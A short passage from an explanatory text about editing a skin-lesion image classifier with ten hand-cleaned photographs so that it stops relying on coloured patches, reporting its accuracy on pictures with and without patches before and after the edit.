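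The person has to supply the cleaned picture, so they must know what to remove. In photographs of skin lesions, the researchers covered coloured patches by hand with skin from elsewhere in the picture. The original model correctly classified 87.5% of the test pictures with patches and 61.5% of those without. After they edited it with ten cleaned pictures, its accuracy was 62.5% and 61.0%, respectively. The model had largely stopped relying on the patches, but it was no better at recognising lesions in pictures without them.
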